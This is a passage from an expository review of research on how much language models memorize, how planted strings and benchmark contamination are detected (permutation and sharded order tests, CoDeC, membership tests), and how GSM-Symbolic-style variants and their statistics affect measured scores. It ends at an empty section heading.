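The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on the training and on what the model has to store. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same kind of sequence and got 3.04 bits per parameter after retraining all of a small model for 16,000 steps, and 3.95 after 256,000 steps. Adapters, which are small sets of new weights added to a frozen model, stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for random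 labels. For random sequences of 100 zeros and ones, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, estimated 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, counting only sequences that the model predicted with at least 90 percent accuracy.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the idea that storage grows only in proportion to size. They carefully tuned one-layer models and trained them on random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, showing each fact up to 40,000 times. The smallest width (the length of the model's internal vectors) that allowed perfect recall grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which they tested up to 49,920. But their main parameter count excludes the table that holds a vector for each vocabulary item, and this table grew with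 the number of facts. Some of the extra storage may be in that table, so the result need not conflict with a roughly constant number of bits per parameter overall.

### Practice at memorizing

Nguyen and colleagues also found that models get faster at memorizing. Partway through training, the team replaced all the random sequences with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. After the switch, their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, could memorize some new sequences after seeing them once.

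To find out what had carried over, they combined the attention weights from the end of training with the feed-forward layers from just before the switch. This hybrid predicted the old sequences better than chance, although the fully trained model had forgotten them. The feed-forward layers evidently stored the sequences themselves, while attention had learned a reusable way of telling sequences apart. Even from data with no pattern, the models had learned a general way to store more of it.

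### From random strings to real text

*How much do language models memorize?* repeats the capacity experiment with deduplicated 64-token passages of web text. As the training set grew, unintended memorization rose until it filled the model's capacity, then fell. Predictions on unseen text got worse as the data approached capacity and improved rapidly once the data exceeded it. The researchers suggest that a model that can't store each passage separately has to store what the passages share.

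With small training sets, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. With large ones, they could still complete some, but they completed unseen passages about equally often, so an exact completion was no longer evidence that the model had stored the passage.

A model with 20 million parameters, trained on more text than it could hold, still stored a few passages, mostly ones with rare words or in languages other than English. It could reproduce one Japanese passage when given a single token. Planted random strings resemble these passages more than they resemble ordinary prose, so they are probably a better guide to whether a model will leak a password than to whether it has stored a typical news article.

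The number of repetitions a model needs to memorize a planted string also varies. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of English, planting book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. Models memorized a text better when it made up a larger share of the corpus, so a password that appeared once was more at risk in a small corpus than in a large one. Models could also forget texts that appeared only early in training.

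Whether a model memorizes a planted string can also depend on how often other planted strings appear. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite emails that ended in random four-digit codes. Codes that appeared twice had an exposure well above chance when other codes in the training data appeared up to 64 times, but their exposure was at chance when every planted code appeared just twice. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that the frequent codes may have given the model practice at storing codes.

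Schwarzschild and colleagues found that memorization depended even more on the input that came with each code. If the original email showed the code, the model learned to copy it into the rewritten version and memorized almost nothing, even after extensive repetition. The model did memorize codes that were blacked out in the original, because it had no other way to reduce its loss. A secret can therefore appear many times in training without being memorized, if the model can predict it by copying it from the input.

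The training method also affects how much a model memorizes. Tan and colleagues planted random two-digit codes, each containing 6.6 bits of information, as answers to questions. A model trained directly on the answers memorized an average of 5.4 bits of each code planted four times. A model trained with reinforcement learning memorized none, because it rarely guessed a code correctly and so was rarely rewarded.

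A model may memorize a random string but not reproduce it in the text it normally writes. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) points out that such strings are very unlikely continuations of ordinary prompts. Searching a model's output for them can therefore miss leakage of more natural passages. Planted strings with a natural beginning and an unusual ending are more likely to appear in the output.

### Text that is likely without having been stored

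With natural text, a model may give a training passage a high probability because the passage is predictable. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The full sentence may be in the training data, but "John Doe" would be a likely continuation anyway because it is a common placeholder name.

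A common test counts a passage as memorized if its ending *s* has a high probability after its own beginning *p*. The prior-aware metric adds a second condition,

*P*(*s* | *p*) / average of *P*(*s* | *q*) > *n*

where the average is over other beginnings *q*, sampled from the training data, and *n* is a chosen threshold. Exposure keeps the beginning fixed and compares different endings, whereas this ratio keeps the ending fixed and compares different beginnings. A passage about a tributary to Saginaw Bay scored 2.9, and a scrap of markup ending in "South Atlantic Sea Zone" scored 4,052.

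Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization, a more direct measure that takes more compute because it compares a model trained with a passage to one trained without it. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71 across 50 Wikipedia passages. They then applied the ratio to OPT and Llama, two model families with known training data, using 5,000 sampled beginnings for each ending. Between 55 and 90 percent of the passages that passed the common test failed the new one. In a separate set of passages that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40 percent failed.

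These percentages depend on *n*, which Tiwari and colleagues set for each model using endings they knew to be easy to predict. The metric filters out endings that are likely after almost any text, but not endings that a model can work out from the text before them. For a model that can add, the right answer to a twelve-digit addition is likely after its question and very unlikely after almost any other text. If that sum were in the training data, the model would get a high score on it whether or not it had stored the answer. A reference model that can add would correct for this, but finding a suitable one is often difficult.

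### Learning a language while memorizing examples of it

With artificial languages, researchers can measure how well a model could predict a string without having trained on it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, wrote grammars whose rules expand symbols into strings, with a set probability for each rule. Their threshold for each training string is the lowest loss a model reaches on it at any point while training on all the other strings. They say a model trained with the string included has contextually memorized it once its loss on the string falls below that threshold. Retraining for every string would take a lot of compute, so in most experiments they estimated the threshold from unseen strings of similar frequency.

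They compared this measure, contextual memorization, with the simpler rule that a string is memorized once its loss falls below 0.2. In one experiment with Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the model memorized the most frequent of three strings first under the simpler rule, at the 6th pass through the data, and the others at the 10th and 12th. Contextual memorization gave the reverse order. The frequent string shared more of its grammar rules with other strings, so the model could predict it fairly well without having seen it, and took longer to improve on that prediction.

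The experiments also tested whether a model can learn a language without memorizing examples. When Mistral-7B performed best on unseen strings, it had memorized nearly all the training strings of a less predictable language and a sizable share of those of a more predictable one. Under the fixed threshold, none of the training strings in the first language counted as memorized, but nearly all of those in the second did. With more training data, the model learned the more predictable language better and contextual memorization fell, in line with the results on web text. However, more strings counted as memorized under the fixed threshold.

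## Shuffling a benchmark to detect contamination

If the makers of a benchmark shuffled its questions before publishing them, the published order is random. There are about 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways to order 1,000 questions, and knowing the subject does not help anyone guess the published one. A model that assigns a higher probability to the published order than to other orders has therefore probably trained on the file. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test based on this idea. The test requires only the probabilities that the model gives to text, not the training corpus or the model's weights.

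### The permutation test

The test assumes that the dataset is exchangeable, meaning that every order of its examples was equally likely to be the published one:

P(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) = P(the same examples in any other order)

A list of questions is exchangeable if it was shuffled at random or drawn independently from one source, but not if the questions are sorted by topic or numbered.

To run the test, an auditor joins the questions into one long text in the published order and computes its log-probability under the model. The auditor then does the same for *m* random shuffles. The order affects the result because the model predicts each question from the ones before it. If the model memorized the file, question 18 becomes more likely when it comes right after question 17. If the model never trained on an exchangeable file, the published order is just one more shuffle, equally likely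 to take any rank among the *m* + 1 orders. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the published order) / (1 + *m*)

Suppose the auditor tries 99 shuffles and the published order scores higher than all of them. Then *p* = (1 + 0) / (1 + 99) = 0.01, so without contamination this would happen once in a hundred audits. If four shuffles had scored at least as high, *p* would be 0.05. On Carlini and colleagues' exposure scale, first place among 100 orders corresponds to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

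### Why splitting the file saves computation

With *m* shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(*m* + 1). An auditor who checks many models on many benchmarks needs very small p-values, because some fairly small ones will turn up by chance. Reaching one in a million would require running the model over the whole file a million times. The model must also assign the published order a higher probability than nearly every shuffle, including any it favors for unrelated reasons, such as two near-identical questions landing side by side.

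Oren and colleagues therefore recommend a sharded test. It cuts the file into *r* consecutive pieces, or shards, and shuffles the questions only within each shard. For shard *i*, it computes

*sᵢ* = log P(published order) − average of log P(shuffled order)

Without contamination, these differences average zero. A t-test checks whether their mean is too far above zero to be chance, using

*t* = mean of *s* / (standard deviation of *s* / √*r*)

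Suppose that across 50 shards the published order scores 2 nats higher than the shuffled orders on average, with a standard deviation of 2 nats. Then *t* = 2 / (2 / √50), or about 7.1, and the p-value is about 3 in a billion. With 50 shuffles per shard, this takes about as much computation as a permutation test with 50 shuffles of the whole file. The p-value from that permutation test could not be lower than 1/51, or about 0.02.

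The sharded test gets more information from each shuffle because it measures how much more likely the original order is than the shuffled orders in every shard, whereas the permutation test uses only the original order's rank for the whole file. But the sharded test's p-values are approximate and improve with more data, while the permutation test's are valid for any number of shuffles.

### How many copies the test can detect

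Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and planted ten test sets in the training data. They shuffled each test set before adding it to ensure that its order was arbitrary.

| Test set | Questions | Copies | *p*, permutation test | *p*, sharded test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1,000 | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
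| OpenbookQA | 500 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Natural Questions | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | too small to compute |
| PIQA and three parts of MMLU | 544 to 1,533 | 50 or 100 | 0.01 | too small to compute |

The permutation test used 100 shuffles, so the lowest p-value it could give was 0.01. Matching the sharded test's p-value for MNLI would have taken about 10¹¹ shuffles.

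Both tests missed the three test sets that appeared once and detected the seven that appeared at least ten times. In another experiment with one to seven copies, the sharded test detected some test sets at two copies, and its threshold was around four. That threshold may not hold for other models. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a model would need more copies in a larger corpus, and 20 billion tokens is small by current standards. But larger models memorize more, which could lower the threshold.

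Oren and colleagues then audited four public models, LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, on seven benchmarks. Only one of the 28 p-values was below 0.05, a value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Even if no model were contaminated, the chance of at least one p-value that low in 28 tests would be about 3 percent, and Oren and colleagues advise caution about the result. As a control, they ran the same tests on BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical literature, and found no preference for the published order of any of the seven files.

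MMLU was harder to audit because it consists of 57 files, some of which seem to list their questions in a non-arbitrary order. Oren and colleagues dropped 14 files on which the test flagged BioMedLM or GPT-2, which predates MMLU. Combining the results for the other 43 gave p-values of 0.014 for LLaMA2-7B and 0.011 for Mistral-7B. They consider this a hint of mild contamination, not proof, because the results for different files are not independent and the filter was informal.

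### Translations, and files in a meaningful order

The test checks only whether a model has memorized the order of the questions in a benchmark file. As Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability*, it cannot detect contamination from paraphrases, from a differently formatted copy, or from questions encountered one at a time. It also misses near-duplicates of individual questions and the articles that the benchmark's makers drew questions from.

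In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) measured how much contamination can escape in this way. They translated three multiple-choice benchmarks into seven languages, trained LLaMA3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B on one translation at a time for 36 passes, and tested the models in English. Training on a Spanish translation of MMLU raised LLaMA3-8B's score on the English original from 63.8 to 80.6 percent. A French translation of MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, raised its score from 42.0 to 95.1 percent. Results on the third benchmark, ARC Challenge, were mixed, and a Korean translation lowered LLaMA3-8B's score from 60.8 to 46.2 percent.

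The order test gave a p-value below 0.05 for one of the 42 combinations of model, benchmark and foreign language. About two would be expected by chance even if every model were clean, so the test effectively detected nothing. It also did poorly on models trained on the original English questions, flagging both models trained on MathQA but missing the other four, which scored between 92 and 98 percent on the questions they had memorized. Repeated training on the questions is evidently not enough for the test to work, because a model can learn their order only if consecutive questions appear together in its training examples, which is not guaranteed.

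Yao and colleagues propose changing the options instead of the order, by replacing each wrong option with the right answer to a different question. This makes the question easier for a model that understands it, because many of the new options are irrelevant, but a model that memorized the right answers may recognize every option as a right answer. On the altered MMLU, the clean LLaMA3-8B improved from 63.8 to 90.1 percent, while the model trained on the Spanish translation fell from 80.6 to 62.8 percent. In 41 of the 42 translated cases, the contaminated model's score either rose less than the clean model's or fell. The exception, LLaMA3-8B trained on the German ARC Challenge, had barely benefited from its contamination.

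This method is harder to apply to public models, which have no clean version for comparison. Yao and colleagues named Phi-2 as possibly contaminated because it gained only 1.2 points on the altered MMLU. But Phi-2 scored 23.8 percent on the original and 25.0 percent on the altered version, both close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. A model that could not handle the prompt format would produce the same result.

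The order test can also raise a false alarm when the order of a file is not arbitrary. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, ran the permutation test with 10,000 shuffles on models that answer questions about medical images. On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, the p-value was 0.002 for LLaVA-OneVision and 0.0016 for BLIP-2, a general model with no documented training on medical questions. Xu and colleagues attribute both results to the file's grouping of questions by source slide, which places related questions together. On another benchmark, SLAKE-En, the p-value was 0.0005 for Qwen2.5-VL, while two general models showed no preference for the published order. This is better evidence of contamination.

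They also conclude that OmniMedVQA is contaminated, because all five newer models scored its published order higher than nearly every shuffle (p-values from about 0.0001 to 0.003) and BLIP-2 did not. But BLIP-2's p-value was 1.000, which means that nearly every shuffle scored higher than the published order. If the order were arbitrary, this would be as unlikely as the opposite result. The file's order therefore seems to affect even a model that never trained on it, so the case for contamination is weaker than the five low p-values suggest.

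### Predictions with and without an example

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir et al., 2025) introduces CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), which tests how adding an example from a dataset to the prompt affects a model's predictions of other texts from it. An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps, because it shows the format and vocabulary of the other texts. If the model trained on the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt its recall of memorized text. The test does not depend on the order of examples in the file.

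1. Compute the model's average log-probability per token on a text *x* from the dataset.
2. Put another text from the same dataset in front of *x* and compute the average for *x* again.
3. Subtract the first average from the second to get Δ(*x*).
4. Repeat for the other texts. The contamination score is the percentage of texts for which Δ(*x*) is negative.

For instance, a school mathematics problem about ticket prices helped Pythia-1.4B predict most of a problem about class sizes from a dataset it had not trained on. A physics abstract made the model worse at predicting another physics abstract from a collection it had trained on. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80 percent as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60 percent as no evidence.

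CoDeC had a reported AUC of 99.9 percent on 13 models with known training data. This is the probability that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing would give 50 percent. Scoring datasets by the model's loss gave 75.7 percent. However, the two groups of datasets differed in much more than whether the models had trained on them. The training datasets were collections such as Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks, product reviews and the researchers' own chat logs.

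In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) applied CoDeC to four Pythia models, using the training and test portions of the same four text collections. CoDeC flagged all 32 combinations of model and text, although the models had trained on the text in only half of them. Zawalski and colleagues had also found that training a model on some MMLU questions produced high CoDeC scores on other MMLU questions, and they say that a high score does not prove a dataset was in the training data. CoDeC is better understood as measuring how familiar a model is with a kind of text.

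Even that interpretation sometimes fails. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored above 99 percent on every dataset. Zawalski and colleagues found that it repeatedly predicted the end of the text and the start of a chat or a chain of reasoning, so even putting an identical copy of the text in front made its predictions worse.

Formatting can also lower the score. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) used CoDeC to check the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Qwen3-4B scored 28.2 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for Pythia-1.4B, whose training corpus is older than the benchmark. The researchers then gave new meanings to plus, minus, times and divide, stated the new definitions in each prompt, and recomputed the answers. On this version, all five models they tested scored 0 percent. The word problems themselves had not changed, so the zeros cannot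 mean that the text was new to the models. The scores were more likely zero because every prompt now contained similar definitions, so any example helped predict the next one. Zawalski and colleagues had found that added labels lower the score even on training data.

### Comparison texts that differ in other ways

Researchers use membership tests to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually from how well the model predicts it. To check whether such a test works, they need texts that were not in the training data. Recent articles meet this requirement but cover different events from older ones, so some researchers have used text written by another language model instead.

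Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, showed that replacing unseen human-written text with machine-written text can reverse the result of a test for training data. They compared Wikipedia passages from GPT-Neo 2.7B's training data with unseen Wikipedia passages written by people. A test based on the model's loss had an AUC of 0.66, so it ranked the training passage higher in about two of every three pairs. They then kept the first 30 tokens of each unseen passage and had Llama 3.1-8B write the rest. The AUC fell to 0.20, so the test ranked the machine-written passage as the likelier training text in four of every five pairs.

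This happens because language models write by choosing likely tokens, and other language models tend to assign high probability to the same tokens. A test that looks for easily predicted text therefore tends to misclassify machine-written text as memorized. The effect was strongest when GPT-Neo wrote the comparison passages, with an AUC of 0.02 for one test, but passages written by GPT-3.5 also lowered the loss-based test's AUC to 0.39.

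One of the five tests Naseh and Mireshghallah tried also partly detects machine writing, but in its case this raises the AUC. The test divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, and its AUC stayed above 0.5 with every machine-written comparison set. The AUC was 0.62 against human-written passages and 0.96 against passages by Llama 2-7B. The training passages were the same in both cases, so the increase must come from the comparison texts.

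The same error can affect any test that compares a suspect text with a control. The difference between their scores includes the effects of exposure and of everything else that distinguishes them, such as topic, date, style or difficulty. Collecting more texts estimates the combined effect more precisely but doesn't separate exposure from the rest. Braun therefore requires that, if there were no contamination, someone who saw only the texts could do no better than chance at telling which set each came from. Sets divided by publication date usually fail this requirement. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) turns it into a formal check by requiring that a classifier that sees only the text be unable to separate the sets. Six of the paper's own comparisons failed because the seen and unseen texts came from different corpora.

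Zarzecki and colleagues found that the accuracy of dataset inference depends heavily on the texts used as a control. The method combines several membership scores across a whole dataset and compares them with the scores of an unseen set. It was right in 28 of the 32 Pythia cases when the unseen texts closely matched the dataset. A variant that generates its own comparison texts was right in only 12, because 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark, were too few to train a good generator. Across 25 models and all three methods, including CoDeC, 201 of 335 results were correct.

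A good control does not guarantee that a test can detect much. For tests that average a score over *m* questions, Shihab and colleagues give the approximate share of questions that must be contaminated for an 80 percent chance of detection, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 / (*e* √*m*)

Here *e* is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. If *e* is 0.2 and the benchmark has 1,000 questions, the share is about 39 percent, so the test could find "no evidence" even if a lot of the benchmark were contaminated. The formula is only a rough guide, because the sample sizes calculated from it were unreliable in all nine comparisons that passed Shihab and colleagues' checks.

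### How much exposure changes a score

We can know that a benchmark was in a model's training data without knowing how many points that added to its score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this by controlling which questions each model would see. Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks, half database queries and half data transformations in Python. Each task came with a key and four possible values, and only a private registry linked the key to the right value. A model that had not seen the registry entry could only guess, with a 25 percent chance of being right.

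For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters, one on the registry entries for half of the tasks and the other on the rest. Singh then compared the model's accuracy on each task when using the adapter trained on that task's entry and when using the other adapter. This kept the task's wording and difficulty the same, and both adapters had received the same amount of training.

Exposure raised accuracy in every case, by 3.2 points for Mistral 7B to 10.7 points for Gemma 4 31B, both on the database tasks. Paraphrasing the tasks left the gains almost unchanged, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. Renaming the tables, columns and fields reduced the gains to between 2.8 and 5.6 points. A test for memorized wording could miss this kind of contamination, which still raises scores.

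These gains cannot be used to correct scores on ordinary benchmarks. Each entry appeared 64 times in a short round of additional training, rather than a few times among trillions of tokens. Singh also used the adapters at reduced strength, with scaling factors between 0.28 and 0.44, which presumably affected the gains. Exposure may also add less on ordinary benchmarks, because a model can often work out the answers without having seen them.

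Contamination matters less for comparing models if it raises all their scores by similar amounts. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) separates the score inflation that all models share from the inflation that differs between them. It calibrates its measure of this inflation on 74 models fine-tuned under known conditions and applies it to 47 public ones. It finds that contamination inflated scores but rarely changed the ranking.

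## School mathematics problems with new names and numbers

Researchers can also change a benchmark's questions and see whether a model still answers them correctly. They often use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take a few steps of basic arithmetic. It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, all public. If a model solves a problem about Sophie's toys but fails when Sophie becomes Valeria and the numbers change, it may have relied on its memory of the original, or the new numbers may be harder to add.

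### From a problem to a template

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. Each template keeps the problem's wording but replaces the names and numbers with variables, and specifies which values each variable can take and how the values must relate to each other.

In one original, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She has also bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62, and the model has to work out how many balls were in the tube. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the first three numbers and *t* is the total, the answer is

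*a* = *t* − (*x* + *y* + *z*)

A program draws a name and a set of numbers that satisfy this equation, writes them into the text and records the answer.

| Version | Name | Blocks | Animals | Rings | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sophie | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Generated variant | Valeria | 71 | 47 | 30 | 238 | 90 |
| Another possible variant | Omar | 25 | 60 | 18 | 210 | 107 |

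Some templates need extra conditions, such as a division giving a whole number. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed ten variants of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. Some faulty questions still got through. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) found one variant in which Andre catches six cod and another in which Faisal catches four, but each gives the weights of only three fish. The template apparently varied the number of fish without adding weights for the extra ones.

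### What happened to the scores

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants from each template, for 5,000 questions in all, and tested 25 models. Each prompt began with eight worked examples. They also made harder versions with one or two extra clauses that affect the answer. For example, they added a second price cut after 25 minutes to a problem about the price of a phone call, and then a discount on large bills. A final version added a clause that looks relevant but should not change the answer.

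| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

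With new names and numbers, 22 of the 25 models answered a smaller percentage of problems correctly than they had with the originals, though GPT-4o's drop was only 0.1 percentage points. Changing only the names had little effect, and changing the numbers had more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some test questions may have been in the training data. They also hypothesize that the models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

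The largest drop from new names and numbers, 24.4 points for Gemma-7b, is probably an error. For each of five models, the published results show the same score on the variants, to the decimal, for the base version and the version trained to follow instructions. Even one such match would be very unlikely. When other researchers repeated the test, Gemma-7b scored 48.0 percent on the originals and 47.7 percent on the variants.

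The study also emphasizes how much scores varied between the 50 sets of 100 variants. Gemma2-9b's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, point out that any model that makes occasional arithmetic mistakes should show some variation. If Gemma2-9b had an independent 79 percent chance of solving each question, the standard deviation across sets would be about 4.1 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18. The reported standard deviation was lower, at 3.0, probably because some questions are easy for Gemma2-9b in every version and others are always hard.

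People can also write new problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty, including the number of steps and the size of the answers. Several model families did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the strongest models did about equally well. New stories make it less likely that a model recognizes a particular problem. But a GSM1k problem has no original to compare it with, so the two sets can match in difficulty only on average.

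### Clauses that should not matter

The irrelevant clauses produced the largest drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried starting the prompt with eight solved variants of the same question, without the irrelevant clause. This helped some weaker models a lot, but others barely improved.

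People usually mention a fact because it matters, so a model may treat the extra clause as meant to count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their irrelevant-clause questions, so the new test used 945 questions with clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. Those it rejected included a remark that three of a basketball player's shots were later confirmed as two-pointers rather than three-pointers, which could reasonably change the points total.

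On the 117 remaining questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored within about two points of their accuracy without the clauses, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was also in the original study, so its recovery cannot be due to a newer model.

The check may have removed difficult clauses along with ambiguous ones, because the language model that chose which clauses to keep may tend to call a clause ambiguous when it would mislead other language models. A second check, by Claude Opus, kept 36 percent of the clauses rather than 12 and often disagreed with the first, but the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Ambiguity therefore probably explains much of the original drop, though not every mistake, since a clause saying that some kiwis are small does not change how many kiwis there are.

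### Fifty variants are not fifty independent problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether scores dropped by a statistically significant amount when names and numbers changed, by comparing the 50 scores on the variants with the score on the originals. Their t-test treated the original score as exact, even though it came from only 100 questions. For Gemma2-9b, the standard error of the average variant score was 3.0/√50, or about 0.4 points, so the 7.9-point drop appeared highly significant. But the original score of 87 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, eight times as large.

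Ivanova and colleagues used a test that allows for chance in both scores and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, three did worse on the variants and Llama3-8b did better. Two of the four, Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, are among the models with suspicious duplicate scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in an appendix that the results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, which they do not share.

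Ivanova and colleagues did not have the answers to individual questions, so they had to assume that every question was equally hard. In fact, a model that can solve Valeria's problem can probably solve Omar's too. If *ρ* is the correlation between a model's results on two variants of one template, then *N* answers, with *m* variants per template, carry about as much information about average accuracy as

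*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. With 5,000 answers, 50 variants per template and a correlation of 0.5, this is 5,000 / 25.5, or about 196. Even an unlimited number of variants would not raise it above 200. More templates would help much more than more variants.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again and analyzed every answer with a mixed model, a statistical method that separates the effect under study from differences between the test items. If *p* is the probability that the language model answers a question from template *t* correctly, then

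ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*V* + *uₜ*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. *V* is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, so *β*₁ measures the effect of changing the names and numbers. The random effect *uₜ* is an adjustment for each template, positive for easy templates and negative for hard ones. The method assumes these adjustments follow a normal distribution and estimates their spread. An original and its variants share one adjustment, so a difficult template does not count as 50 separate pieces of evidence that variants are difficult.

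To measure the uncertainty in *β*₁, they drew templates at random with replacement, keeping each original with its 50 variants, and refitted the mixed model. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. Drawing individual answers would have repeated the mistake of treating them as independent.

Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, and all 8 did worse on the variants. The largest change was in phi-2, whose odds of answering a variant correctly were 0.23 times its odds on the original. If phi-2 had an even chance of solving an original problem, its chance of solving the variant would be about 19 percent. For gemma-2-9b, the odds ratio was 0.43, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.92, so the effect could be anything from very large to slight.

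Even if changing names and numbers had no effect, about one of the 20 tests would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. After Długosz and colleagues corrected for this, only phi-2's result remained significant.

This doesn't show that the other models were unaffected. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 7.1 points lower on the variants and still missed the threshold. Overall, 19 of the 20 models scored lower, and the average change was a drop of 5.3 points. These are not 19 independent results, because the models all answered the same questions and many of the models are closely related. But a pattern this consistent probably has a cause, even if the data are too limited to establish it for each model separately.

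### The variants had larger numbers

One likely cause is that the program drew larger numbers than those in the original problems. The template for Sophie's problem requires a total between 100 and 500 and an answer between 85 and 200. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the original total of 62 and answer of 14 are both outside these ranges, so the template cannot produce the original problem.

They estimated how much this one template would affect a model that always chose the right operations. Phi-3.5-mini would do all the arithmetic correctly 82.1 percent of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6 percent with smaller ranges that include the original values. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's reported 5.9-point drop on the whole test. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

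Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the two sets and found a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 0.12 (*p* < 0.001). This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so the proportion of numbers up to some value differs between the sets by 12 percentage points, and the variants have the larger numbers.

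To separate this from the effect of unfamiliar questions, they gave each question a score for the size of its numbers,

*γ* = Σ log₁₀(*n*)

where the sum runs over the whole numbers *n* in the text. Sophie's problem scores 5.1 and Valeria's 7.4. They then added *γ* to the mixed model. For phi-2, each additional unit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so the larger numbers alone would reduce its odds on Valeria's problem to a little over half its odds on Sophie's.

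With *γ* included, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant for four of the eight models, but it did not disappear. The odds ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49 for gemma-2b and from 0.50 to 0.58 for gemma-7b-it, but it rose more for Phi-3.5-mini, from 0.33 to 0.59. Larger numbers seem to explain part of the drop in these models, though how much is uncertain. The score also leaves out fractions, decimals and the number of carries, so it may miss some of the extra difficulty.

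### Why individual models did worse

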